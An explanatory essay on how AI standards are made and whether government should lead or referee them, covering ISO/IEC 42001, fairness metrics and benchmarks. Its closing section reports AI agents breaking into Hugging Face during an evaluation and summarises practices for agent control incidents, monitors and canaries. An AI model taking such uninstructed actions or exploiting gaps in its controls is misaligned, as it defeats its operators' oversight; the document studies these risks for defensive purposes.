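# Government as Leader and Referee in Setting AI Safety, Ethics and Control Standards

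## What is a technical standard, and how does it come to bind anyone?

AI standards are published documents that set out how to build, test, describe or manage AI systems. Private organisations write most of them, and companies mostly follow them by choice. Some cover engineering details such as the format of a log file, while others address questions usually left to law or conscience, such as whether a system treats job applicants fairly or whether its operators can shut it down. Governments already take part by measuring, funding, buying and legislating. Some proposals go further and would create an agency to act as a referee, ruling on which safety practices are best and which developers meet them.

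A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or definitions for repeated common use. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instruction to US agencies on standards, defines the term about as broadly but excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A page of principles on an AI company's website is therefore not a standard in this sense.

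Three kinds of technical standard matter for AI. A safety standard is a requirement meant to keep a system from causing harm through accident or misuse. An ethics standard turns a value such as fairness, privacy or transparency into a requirement that someone can check. A control standard is a requirement meant to keep a system within the limits its operators set and ensure that it can be corrected or shut down.

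### Four kinds of standard

Interoperability standards make separately built things fit together. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the example of shipping containers, whose dimensions are set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so a crane in one port can lift a container packed in another. For AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the international committee for AI standards, has been working on a common information model for logging events in AI systems. Such a model could let an investigator read two vendors' logs with the same tool.

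Measurement standards specify how to measure something, but don't by themselves set a pass mark. The octane number on a petrol pump is meaningful only because laboratories agree on the test that produces it. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists several measurement standards for AI, including ISO/IEC TS 4213, which provides methods for assessing how well machine-learning systems classify items.

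A product performance standard states a result that the product must achieve. A bicycle helmet, for example, has to keep the shock to the head below a limit when a tester drops it on an anvil. IEEE 7001, from the engineers' professional organisation IEEE, defines measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so a buyer can demand a given level. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prefer standards that state the required result over those that prescribe a design, because the maker can then look for a better way to achieve it.

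Management process standards apply to an organisation rather than its products. A familiar example is ISO 9001, on quality management, which factories cite to reassure customers abroad. In 2023 ISO and its partner in computing standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. It covers how an organisation that makes or uses AI sets policy, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects faults.

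Standards of all four kinds also differ in the incentives to follow them, and this difference matters more for the question of government. A phone is more useful the more phones it can call, so once makers agree on a protocol, nobody gains by leaving it. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A pollution limit is a prisoner's dilemma, because each factory saves money by ignoring the limit whatever its neighbours do. Cihon calls the first type "network standards" and the second "enforced standards", since the second type needs some institution that rewards compliance or punishes defection. He expected a process standard for safety in basic AI research to be an enforced standard, and unlikely to appear without a concerted effort, because such research is so far from any market transaction in which a customer could ask for the standard.

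### From proposal to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a good example of how standards are made. It was developed by SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint information-technology committee of ISO and the IEC. The subcommittee's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, but the American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit. ANSI also runs the subcommittee's secretariat.

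A project starts with a proposal, which the member bodies vote on. ISO asks for a majority in favour and for at least five members who will nominate experts to work on the document. The vote takes about three months. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) opened one on 29 October 2024 and closed it on 22 January 2025. 42001 had passed this stage by September 2020, when ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020) listed it among newly started projects.

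A working group then writes the text. Its members serve as individual experts and do not speak for their countries. When they are satisfied, the draft goes to the committee, where the national bodies comment on successive versions until they reach consensus. Consensus here means general agreement, so a country can be overruled. In October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 gave a different AI standard nine more months over the United Kingdom's recorded objection.

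The enquiry ballot comes next and is open to every national body in ISO. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. National bodies consult at home before they vote. At the turn of 2022–23, the AI Standards Hub, a British website, urged readers to send comments on the draft of 42001 to BSI, the UK's national standards body. A draft that passes now goes straight to publication, according to training material from Standards Norway (2024), unless the committee's leaders want a final yes-or-no ballot, which lasts two months. ISO/IEC circulated a final draft of 42001 dated 22 September 2023 and published the standard on 18 December, more than three years after the business plan. In July 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards issued the identical text as an Indian standard.

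Publishing a standard sets requirements but doesn't establish who meets them. That is the job of conformity assessment, which means checking a product or organisation against a standard by test, audit or inspection. A company can assess itself and declare the result, or a customer can audit a supplier. An outside firm can also carry out the audit and issue a certificate, which is what most people mean by "certified". Because a certificate is only as reliable as the certifier, separate bodies check that certifiers are competent, a process called accreditation. A sales listing for ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) pairs BSI, which both certifies companies and helps write standards, with the British accreditor UKAS, and the certifier Bureau Veritas with the French accreditor COFRAC.

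ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for firms that certify against 42001. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as a supplement to its general rules for certifiers. BSI presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has an interest in saying so, since it sells these certificates and would gain if cheaper rivals left the market. But the gap was real, because BSI had already certified businesses against 42001, including KPMG Australia, before any international rules for AI audits were finished.

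ISO 42001 certification implies little about any particular AI system. Under the standard, an organisation sets its own AI objectives in line with its own AI policy, and ISO/IEC deliberately left out specific guidance on how to run processes such as risk management. Certification shows that a company has a working procedure for deciding which risks to treat and how, but it does not require any model to pass a test.

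Agarwal and Nene describe five layers, running from law through standards, assessment procedures and testing tools to certification. They find that the problem lies in the middle layers, because laws often require something, such as fairness, without any agreed procedure for checking it. For AI incident reporting, they find that most countries have no legal duty, no shared categories, no procedure and no certification.

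### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a company may find it cannot do business without it. The pressure can come from several sources. Suppose a hospital is buying software that sorts patients by urgency.

The hospital can write the standard into the contract, so that a vendor who lets the certificate lapse is in breach. This binds only the two parties. But if the hospital is public, and the health ministry puts the same clause into every tender, each vendor who wants government business has to comply, and few will keep a separate, laxer way of working for private customers. The vendor's insurer can also ask for the certificate before it covers claims from injured patients, or charge more without it.

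Then a patient is harmed and sues. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the vendor took the care that a reasonable vendor would have taken, which lawyers call the standard of care. A published standard is evidence of what that care involves. A vendor who ignored it will have to explain why, while one who followed it has a good argument but usually no guarantee of winning, because a whole trade can be careless. A standard can carry this weight in court even if no official has approved it.

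A privately written standard becomes law for everyone within its scope when a statute or regulation cites it and requires compliance. The standards body usually holds the copyright, so people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to work with the publishers on access. The citation also normally refers to one edition, which can become outdated, and agencies are supposed to review such references every three to five years. European law takes a less strict approach with harmonised standards, under which a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the law.

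A safe harbour is gentler still. It protects a vendor from some legal liability if the vendor meets a stated condition, such as complying with a standard. The vendor can ignore the standard but then faces more risk in court.

Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to base their mandatory product rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A standard that SC 42 approves can therefore shape the product law of a country whose experts had little part in writing it.

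ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, is Cihon's best evidence of how much such pressure can achieve without a direct legal command. By 2017 companies held over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certifying a single facility could cost upwards of $100,000. Much of what they paid for was a good reputation with environmental regulators. The number of certificates is a poor measure of the effect on pollution, however, and Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems.

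### The roles of government, and what makes a referee

A government can take part in this system at almost any stage. As a measurer, it develops tests and reference data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the country's measurement institute, and its centre CAISI tests the most capable AI models. As a convener, a government brings competitors together. NIST also chairs a committee that coordinates federal agencies' work on standards and helps them align with industry before international meetings. As a funder, a government gives grants or pays for travel, secretarial work or trial testing. As a buyer, it puts standards into its contracts. Its other two roles, regulator and referee, are easy to confuse.

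A regulator sets rules in advance and can, on its own authority, fine those who break them or order their products off the market. A referee agency decides between competing standards, or judges which practices are best and who meets them. Unlike a referee in sport, it cannot itself penalise a developer that falls short. The developer loses something only if others rely on the finding. A buyer may go elsewhere, an insurer may raise the premium, a court may treat the finding as evidence, or a legislature may have made a safe harbour depend on it. One agency can hold both powers. If a statute attaches an automatic penalty to every adverse finding, the referee becomes the fact-finding arm of a regulator.

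The word "referee" also covers two different jobs. One is choosing between rival standards, as when two industry groups have each written a format and the market is waiting for a decision. The agency may need to make that choice only once. The other job is judging which companies meet the best practice. The agency must do this again for every new product, and it cannot do so without evidence from inside the companies it is judging.

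Cihon's distinction between network and enforced standards suggests that refereeing between safety practices is also harder than refereeing between technical formats. If the rivals are network standards, a ruling needs little enforcement, because everyone gains from using the same format, including those who backed the loser. But each developer may still save money by ignoring a ruling that a certain safety practice is best, so that ruling matters only to the extent that one of the routes to legal force backs it. An agency's success at picking a technical format is therefore weak evidence that it could judge safety practices well.

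A government acting as referee can also accept more than one standard as proof that a supplier meets a requirement. The Office of Management and Budget lists reasons for an agency to do this: it gives producers more flexibility, improves competition, and may let a firm satisfy American and foreign rules at the same time.

### The American default

In the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, the U.S. Congress told federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies by default to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this if compliance would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, which reports the explanations to Congress each year. President Clinton signed the Act on 7 March 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports*.

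Under Circular A-119, a voluntary consensus body must have an open process, a balance of interests with no single one dominating, due process, a route for appeals, and decisions by general agreement. If such a body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, an agency should take part in the work, or at least monitor it, rather than write its own standard. Officials who take part may vote and chair committees on the same terms as other members, and their participation does not commit the government to the result. Such participation is widespread. In 2016 ASTM International, a large American standards body, counted over 1,400 people from federal agencies on its technical committees. NIST coordinates this work but, according to the Standards Portal, has no control over what other agencies do.

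The presumption in favor of consensus standards leaves agencies room for judgment. The Office of Management and Budget counts a standard as impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's needs or is merely less useful than another. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may develop its own. Agencies also keep every power Congress has given them to decide how much risk is acceptable. They should ordinarily give less scrutiny to a test method that is mainly empirical than to a standard that rests on less objective factors, as much of AI ethics does.

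A referee agency that picked among privately written standards, or checked companies against them, would fit fairly well with the American default of relying on such standards. If it wrote its own account of best practice, it would have to show that no consensus standard could do the job. That may not be hard in parts of AI safety where no such standard exists yet.

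## Why would a government lead instead of leaving AI standards to industry?

Private bodies write most AI standards, and US law tells federal agencies to use those standards before writing their own. Anyone who wants the government to lead must therefore show that industry alone would fail to write or follow some needed standard. Researchers and advocacy groups argued this to US officials in two public consultations, in 2016 and 2019, while others told the officials to stay out.

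### The 2016 consultation

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how the government should prepare for AI. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics, including "the safety and control issues for AI", but none mentioned standards. That September, Felten and Lyons (2016), two White House technology officials, counted 161 responses and published them.

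In the published file, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one person's whole entry is "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably meaning Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. But several people asked for standards, whether or not they used the word. Daniel Bryant, a software engineer, wanted a universal replacement for the PDF format that machines could read reliably, which would be an interoperability standard. Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind wanted officials to require transparency from every algorithm that filters or interprets data for courts and police, which comes close to an ethics standard.

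The proposal closest to a control standard appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection of responses compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with long-term AI risk. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep oversight. He warned that automated systems make decisions faster and on a broader scale than people can monitor, and noted that firms in high-speed trading had already raced one another to decide as quickly as possible.

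Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, then a libertarian advocacy group in Washington, was among the sceptics of government leadership. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, argued that private developers were well placed to manage the risks and that "regulators should stand down for the time being". He wanted them to intervene only after a cost-benefit analysis of real harms and benefits. His evidence included OpenAI, which then described itself as a non-profit with no need to make money. OpenAI has since built a large commercial business, which weakens the example. But his advice was conditional, so someone who agreed with it in 2016 could consistently favour intervention today. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was blunter and wanted OSTP to help dispel "prevalent alarmist myths about AI", according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology.

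How worried respondents were about advanced AI did not reliably predict what they wanted from government. Nate Soares of MIRI took the long-term danger very seriously, yet he advised against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and AI research could do so much good. Smith, who reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, was the one who raised legal limits on machine decisions.

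The White House mostly favored caution about intervening. In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) held that fears of superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible and to fund research on the longer-term ones.

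### The 2019 responses and Cihon's report

In 2019, NIST asked the public what to include in its plan for federal work on AI standards. An executive order had required the institute to draft the plan.

Three research and advocacy groups, the Center for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, responded jointly in *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019). They took up Cihon's point that market pressure to follow standards is weak in basic research, where a developer may first create a dangerous capability. They wrote that "without greater government involvement, this need will not be met," referring to the need for research, measurement and standards in AI safety.

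The groups proposed a fairly modest form of leadership. They wanted federal officials to join the work at ISO and IEEE, pay for academics and start-ups to attend, fund the research that good standards depend on, and signal that standards might later become purchasing requirements. NIST would also build a national testbed for AI. Agencies would write their own standards only if the international ones proved impractical. The groups also suggested a checklist for researchers to complete before implementing a system, recording its exact specification, the measures taken to make it robust, and the methods for checking it. In July the groups wrote again, in Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), asking NIST to add robustness, security and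 safety to a list of agreed aims in its draft.

The Center for Human Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, told NIST that it wanted every developer that deploys an AI system in the United States to publish the system's possible side effects. Companies with many users would also have to hire outside auditors to study those users over time. The group's example was a ten-year study covering addiction, memory and literacy. It pointed out that no city would let a private company build a district for thousands of people without zoning rules or an environmental impact report.

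Cihon, whose report came out two months before the joint response, also wanted stronger safety standards but saw no need for a new institution. ISO's information-security standard had already reached 159 countries, with nearly 40,000 certificates. Experts can continue their research while serving on a standards committee, but they have to give it up to join a regulatory agency. If governments later created a specialised agency, it could adopt the standards that existed by then. Cihon acknowledged a weakness in his plan: the leading AI laboratories that shared his concerns were conspicuously absent from the committees, which therefore couldn't draw on their expertise.

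The joint response cites Cihon's report, and the same Oxford centre was involved in both, so they are better read as one argument than as two independent findings.

### Who pays for a safety standard, and who benefits

One argument for government leadership is that developers underinvest in safety when much of the harm falls on others. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $3 million and prevents, on average, $10 million of harm. The developer would have borne $2 million of that harm through lost sales and damaged equipment, and strangers would have borne the other $8 million, which economists call an externality. The developer skips the test because it costs more than the $2 million it would save the company, although running it would have left society $7 million better off.

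A voluntary certificate narrows the gap only if customers will pay at least $1 million extra for a tested product. They may do so if the test protects them, but they have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

Liability could also lead the developer to run the test, so this example alone doesn't show that a government should lead on standards. If courts made the developer pay for half of the strangers' losses, its stake would rise from $2 million to $6 million, and it would run the test without being required to. But liability works only if a victim can trace the harm to the developer and the developer has enough money to pay. The case for setting a requirement in advance is therefore stronger for harms that are untraceable or too large for the developer to pay for.

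There are also too few standards to follow. Someone has to work out how to measure whether a model is robust, and once the method is public, every rival can use it for free. The Future of Life Institute made a related point in 2016, in a response that MIRI excerpted. It said that AI research had entered a cycle in which profits from AI systems fund more research, and that this cycle can leave work on safety and ethics short of money. A government can fix this by funding the work, which it can do without power over anyone.

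### Two games

Whether a government also needs power depends on why companies fail to agree. Two small games show the difference.

In the first example, companies A and B each have their own format for reporting AI incidents. Both gain from using the same format, because investigators and customers can then read all the reports together, but each wants that format to be its own. A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

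| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If A expects B to use X, A gets 3 from X and nothing from Y, so it uses X. B likewise uses X if it expects A to. Once both have settled on a format, neither gains by switching alone. Reaching that agreement is difficult because each may hold out for its favourite. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other's choice, each company chooses its own format three times in five. They then fail to match 52% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 1.2.

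Suppose an agency announces that the format is X. B would have preferred Y, but it gets 2 by complying and 0 by resisting. It also does better than in the standoff, where it could expect 1.2. The agency needs no fines, and in this game it doesn't need to pick the right format. A public coin toss would work, and would give each company 2.5 on average. The agency's skill matters only if one format is better or if switching is expensive. If B has spent so much on Y that moving to X would leave it with a payoff of −1, it will ignore the ruling and take the 0. Cihon observes that even technical formats become political when they heavily favour one side, as happened with shipping containers and 5G. The US communications regulator has met this problem in broadcasting.

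In the second game the companies decide whether to run a costly safety test before releasing a model. A company that skips the test gets to market sooner. If both skip it, accidents damage trust in the whole industry.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. So A gains 1 by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing.

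If an agency only announces that testing is the best practice, both companies may sincerely agree but still skip it, because the announcement doesn't change their payoffs. A penalty of 2 for skipping makes testing the better choice for A whether B tests (3 against 2) or skips (0 against −1). A reward of 2 for testing, such as a government contract or protection from lawsuits, has the same effect. Any penalty or reward above 1 is enough if the agency always knows who skipped. If it catches only one skipper in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. An agency with poor access to the companies therefore has to threaten a much larger penalty to get the same result.

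The Center for Human Compatible AI described a real case of this kind, in which companies and researchers seldom discuss the bad side effects of their own work because they fear losing funding or public favour to rivals who stay quiet. Smith's trading firms are in much the same position, since each has to be fast because the others are.

Sceptics can fairly reply that companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two companies each agree to test until the other skips a test, and then to stop testing for good. A company that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while one that keeps testing gets 3 every time. Continuing to test is the better choice if the company values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. So an industry can sometimes police itself without any official penalty, and a published ruling helps by settling what counts as cheating. But each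 company has to be able to see what the other did, and the agreement gets harder to maintain as new companies enter.

Self-policing also depends on accidents hurting the companies themselves. If accidents hurt only strangers, both companies may do best when both skip safety precautions, and they would have no reason to make the agreement. An industry pact can solve a dilemma among its members, but the pressure to prevent harm to outsiders has to come from someone who represents those outsiders, usually a court or a government.

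### The case against government leadership

One objection is that officials understand AI less well than the people building it. Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, asked policymakers to be humble about their ability to forecast the technology or its crises. The Berkeley group accepted that companies will always understand their own products earlier and better than outsiders do, but concluded that companies should therefore have to publish what they know. That is a reasonable reply, but a company with something to hide will write a reassuring report unless somebody competent can check it.

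This objection matters a great deal when an agency enforces a safety practice, which is also when the argument for government leadership is strongest. It matters little when an agency picks a common format.

Thierer and colleagues also worried that government would regulate too early and hold the technology back. They favoured "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default and government deals with problems as they appear, and they argued that American internet policy in the 1990s had shown that this works. Much of their worry was about ethics rules. They found that many of the responses to OSTP had called for precautionary intervention, and that fear of discrimination motivated the most restrictive requests more often than fear of job losses did. They objected to a separate White House proposal that programmers build "equal opportunity by design" into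 their systems, because it might let regulators control every step of writing code.

Early AI rules could go wrong by requiring a flawed method. The field's standard approach was to build a machine to pursue an objective that people fix in advance. The Berkeley group told NIST that this was a mistake because people can't state their objectives completely. If the group is right, a government that had written the usual methods of 2019 into law would have required developers to make that mistake.

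The usual reply is to use performance standards, which leave the method open. The three groups that wrote jointly to NIST praised federal policy for favouring such standards. Performance standards help only when someone can measure the result, however, and nobody could measure some safety properties, which is partly why the same groups asked for research money.

A better reply to the case for waiting is that delay can also do harm. Thierer and colleagues wrote that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". That is good advice when harm shows up quickly and someone can undo it. A company can correct a biased hiring tool next year, although the people it turned away will not get those jobs back. Systems that act faster than anyone can watch, which concerned Smith, leave less time for correction. Most of the disagreement is about which kind of harm to expect. Hagemann expected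 little of the harder-to-correct kind from the AI of 2016.

The government may also end up protecting large companies from small ones. Cihon puts the cost of certifying one facility against ISO's environmental standard at $100,000, which is a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year and one ten-thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Large companies can also spare staff to shape the rules. Leaving standards to industry doesn't remove this problem, since the same companies can send the most people to private committees. The three groups proposed funding travel for start-ups and academics and giving small businesses technical help, which would reduce the imbalance but not end it.

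The argument was still going in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on computing, posted 10,068 responses. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted voluntary, flexible standards developed closely with industry, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI Action Plan takes shape*. Carvão, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studied the responses, found broad support for light regulation among companies, but also considerable differences between them. Civil society groups put more weight on reducing risk and on accountability.

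### Early designs for an institution

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, called for an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and a government agency to certify that AI programs are safe, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* in Issues in Science and Technology. The agency would have leverage because certification would reduce a developer's liability. In the second game, this is a reward for testing, and it would work if it was worth more to the developer than skipping the tests.

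Two other designs relied more on coordination and expertise. Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, proposed a governance coordinating committee. They had observed that many organisations were working on the same technology but knew little about one another. The committee would follow developments, point out gaps and bring the parties together. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a report on workshops about AI governance, describes a similar mixture of law, standards, insurance policies, industry self-governance and technical safeguards. By 2018 Marchant and Wallach wanted an international committee with regional counterparts. Insurers, journals, research funders, courts and governments would give its recommendations force.

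Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, proposed a federal AI authority in the same year. The authority would gather AI specialists inside the government and lend their expertise to existing regulators. It would also look for gaps in the law and help agencies buy AI responsibly.

The committee would do well in the first game, because it could bring the rivals together and make one choice obvious. In the second game, it would depend on others being willing to punish. Insurers have a motive to do so, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. But a journal that rejects careless research may lose the paper to a competitor, so journals face a prisoner's dilemma too. Public Knowledge's authority addresses the objection about knowledge more directly, because the government would employ people who understand the systems. Its influence over developers would still have to come from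 government purchases and the regulators it advised. Neither plan centred on deciding which developer's safety practice is best, a task the 2026 referee proposal would give to an agency.

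## Can safety, ethics and human control be written as testable requirements?

An agency that ruled on which developers follow the best practice would need requirements it could check. A requirement is testable if two competent inspectors, given the same evidence, would nearly always reach the same verdict. "The system shall be fair" is not testable, because honest people disagree about what fairness is. Inspectors can test the shock limit for bicycle helmets, but only because the standard also specifies the height of the drop and the dummy head inside the helmet.

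Agarwal and Nene separate requirements from test methods for this reason. Standards bodies have written test methods for a few narrow properties of AI systems. For example, ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess whether a neural network still works when somebody alters its inputs to fool it, and IEEE 3129 covers the robustness of image-recognition services. Broader properties are harder to test, for reasons that differ between ethics, safety and control.

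### Transparency by degrees

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, told a House of Lords committee in 2017 that standards are where people "express, articulate and formalise ethical principles". He was then chairing the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a transparency standard. In the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017), he argued that it should always be possible to find out why an AI made a particular decision. He accepted that this would rule out deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

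IEEE 7001 grades transparency from level 0, meaning none, to level 5, with a separate scale for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

For the hospital software that sorts patients by urgency, level 1 of the scale for users requires that a nurse get documentation with example scenarios and the general principles of operation. Level 2 requires interactive training in which the nurse can rehearse using the software. At level 3, the software must briefly and immediately explain what it has just done whenever the nurse asks. At level 4, the nurse must be able to ask what it would do in some other situation. At level 5, the explanation must be continuous and adapt to what the nurse needs to know.

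An inspector can test the level 3 clause by running fifty made-up patients through the software, asking for a reason each time and recording whether a short answer appears. Two inspectors would agree on the result.

Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether the software's explanations were true. The software might give a fast pulse as the reason for ranking a patient third when the ranking depended mostly on the patient's age. An inspector could rerun the case with a normal pulse, and if the patient still came third, the explanation would look doubtful. This check is manageable for a system with a dozen inputs but much harder for a language model, whose input may be a long conversation.

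IEEE 7001 also does not specify which level a product needs. A hospital, health ministry or legislature has to decide that, which means much of the ethical judgment remains after engineers finish the standard.

### Why a fairness standard has to choose

Fairness poses a different problem because several reasonable definitions of it conflict. Suppose a lender uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and rejects everyone flagged. Two groups of 1,000 people apply. In group A, 500 would default if they got the loan, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 200 would default, a base rate of 20%.

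The lender checks two measures. Precision is the share of flagged people who would have defaulted. The true-positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the software flags. Both are 0.8 in both groups, so the software's flags are equally reliable and it catches defaulters equally well in each group. The lender concludes that the software is fair.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
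| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who would have repaid may disagree. In group A, the software wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who would have repaid, a false-positive rate of 20%. In group B, it wrongly flags 40 of 800, or 5%, so a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to lose a loan by mistake.

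This gap follows from the other figures. Let n be the number of people in a group, b the base rate, t the true-positive rate and p the precision. Then bn people would default, and the software correctly flags tbn of them. Those correct flags are a share p of all the flags, so the software flags tbn/p people altogether, and tbn(1 − p)/p of the flags are wrong. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − b)n people who would have repaid gives:

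false-positive rate = t × (1 − p)/p × b/(1 − b)

If t and p are the same for both groups, only the last factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which explains the fourfold gap. The false-positive rates can match only if the base rates match, if the software never flags anyone wrongly (p = 1), or if it never catches a defaulter (t = 0).

A standard could require equal false-positive rates, but another measure would then have to get worse. Suppose the lender lowers group A's rate to 5% to match group B's and keeps precision at 0.8. The software could then wrongly flag only 25 reliable borrowers in group A, so it could correctly flag only 100 defaulters and would miss the other 400. The lender could also meet the requirement by raising group B's rate to 20%, wrongly refusing another 120 people. That would not help group A, and half the flags in group B would now be wrong.

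Whoever writes a fairness standard therefore has to decide who most needs protection from the software's mistakes. Engineers can calculate the effects of each choice, but they have no special authority to make it. A committee could avoid choosing by requiring developers to publish all the measures. This would be useful to buyers, but a certificate would then show only that somebody had measured the software.

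India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, and it includes a certification process. A buyer who relies on such a rating needs to know which measures it is based on.

The base rates can be wrong too. A lender learns whether people default only if it lends to them. If it used to reject all but the richest applicants from one group, it has little data on the rest of that group, and an inspector who relies on its records will miss the error.

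### Certifying a company and testing a model

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, contains requirements that an auditor can check. Clause 6.1.2, for example, requires a company to assess AI risks with a process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. An auditor can read the written process, pick some past assessments, interview the staff who made them and see whether anyone acted on the findings.

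A company that assesses risks regularly is more likely to notice a new one, so a certificate showing that it does this is some evidence about products it has not built yet. But certification does not require any model to pass a test, so a company with perfect records could still release a model that gives dangerous answers.

Testing the model supplies the missing kind of evidence. One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's centre CAISI. (CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The questions are "dual-use", meaning that an honest chemist or a criminal might ask them, since a procedure for making a useful material may also work for a harmful one.

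Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. They often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question's dual use was. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but the tests showed no such pattern, which an audit of a company's paperwork could not have revealed.

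DualChem's results, however, apply only to particular versions of the models and to questions about chemistry. They don't show how a model would behave after its next update, or what it would do if a user gave it laboratory software to operate. They also aren't a safety standard until someone decides which score is good enough.

Researchers who test models are cautious about such results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that moving from evaluating a model to evaluating a whole system, and then several agents working together, adds sources of variation at each step that affect the final result.

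An AI safety standard probably needs both clauses that require testing and clauses that require a management process. Testing can catch a fault in the current model, and a management process gives the company a reason to test again after it changes the model.

### Ten practices for controlling agents

The nearest thing to an American control standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions themselves, such as running code or sending messages. The agencies wrote them partly because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July.

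The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. A recent executive order directs them to, according to ExecutiveGov.

The practices are based on the concept of a control incident, in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by its operator. The limits may define the task or protect human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An agent can cause a control incident by hacking, making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

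In the preparation phase, practice 1 covers technical controls. Developers give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it where the task ends, and build a way to stop it quickly. Clause 1.5 begins: "Limit SI agent network access, via a strict allowlist where possible." An allowlist names the addresses an agent may reach, and the network blocks the rest. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. Practice 2 covers the staff, who should run drills, agree how to score the severity of an incident, and work with outside auditors. A training run should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

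National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices 3 and 4, which cover detection. Developers monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They also place "canaries", traps that raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Agents should have no access to the monitors or logs, and developers should attack their own monitors to find weak points.

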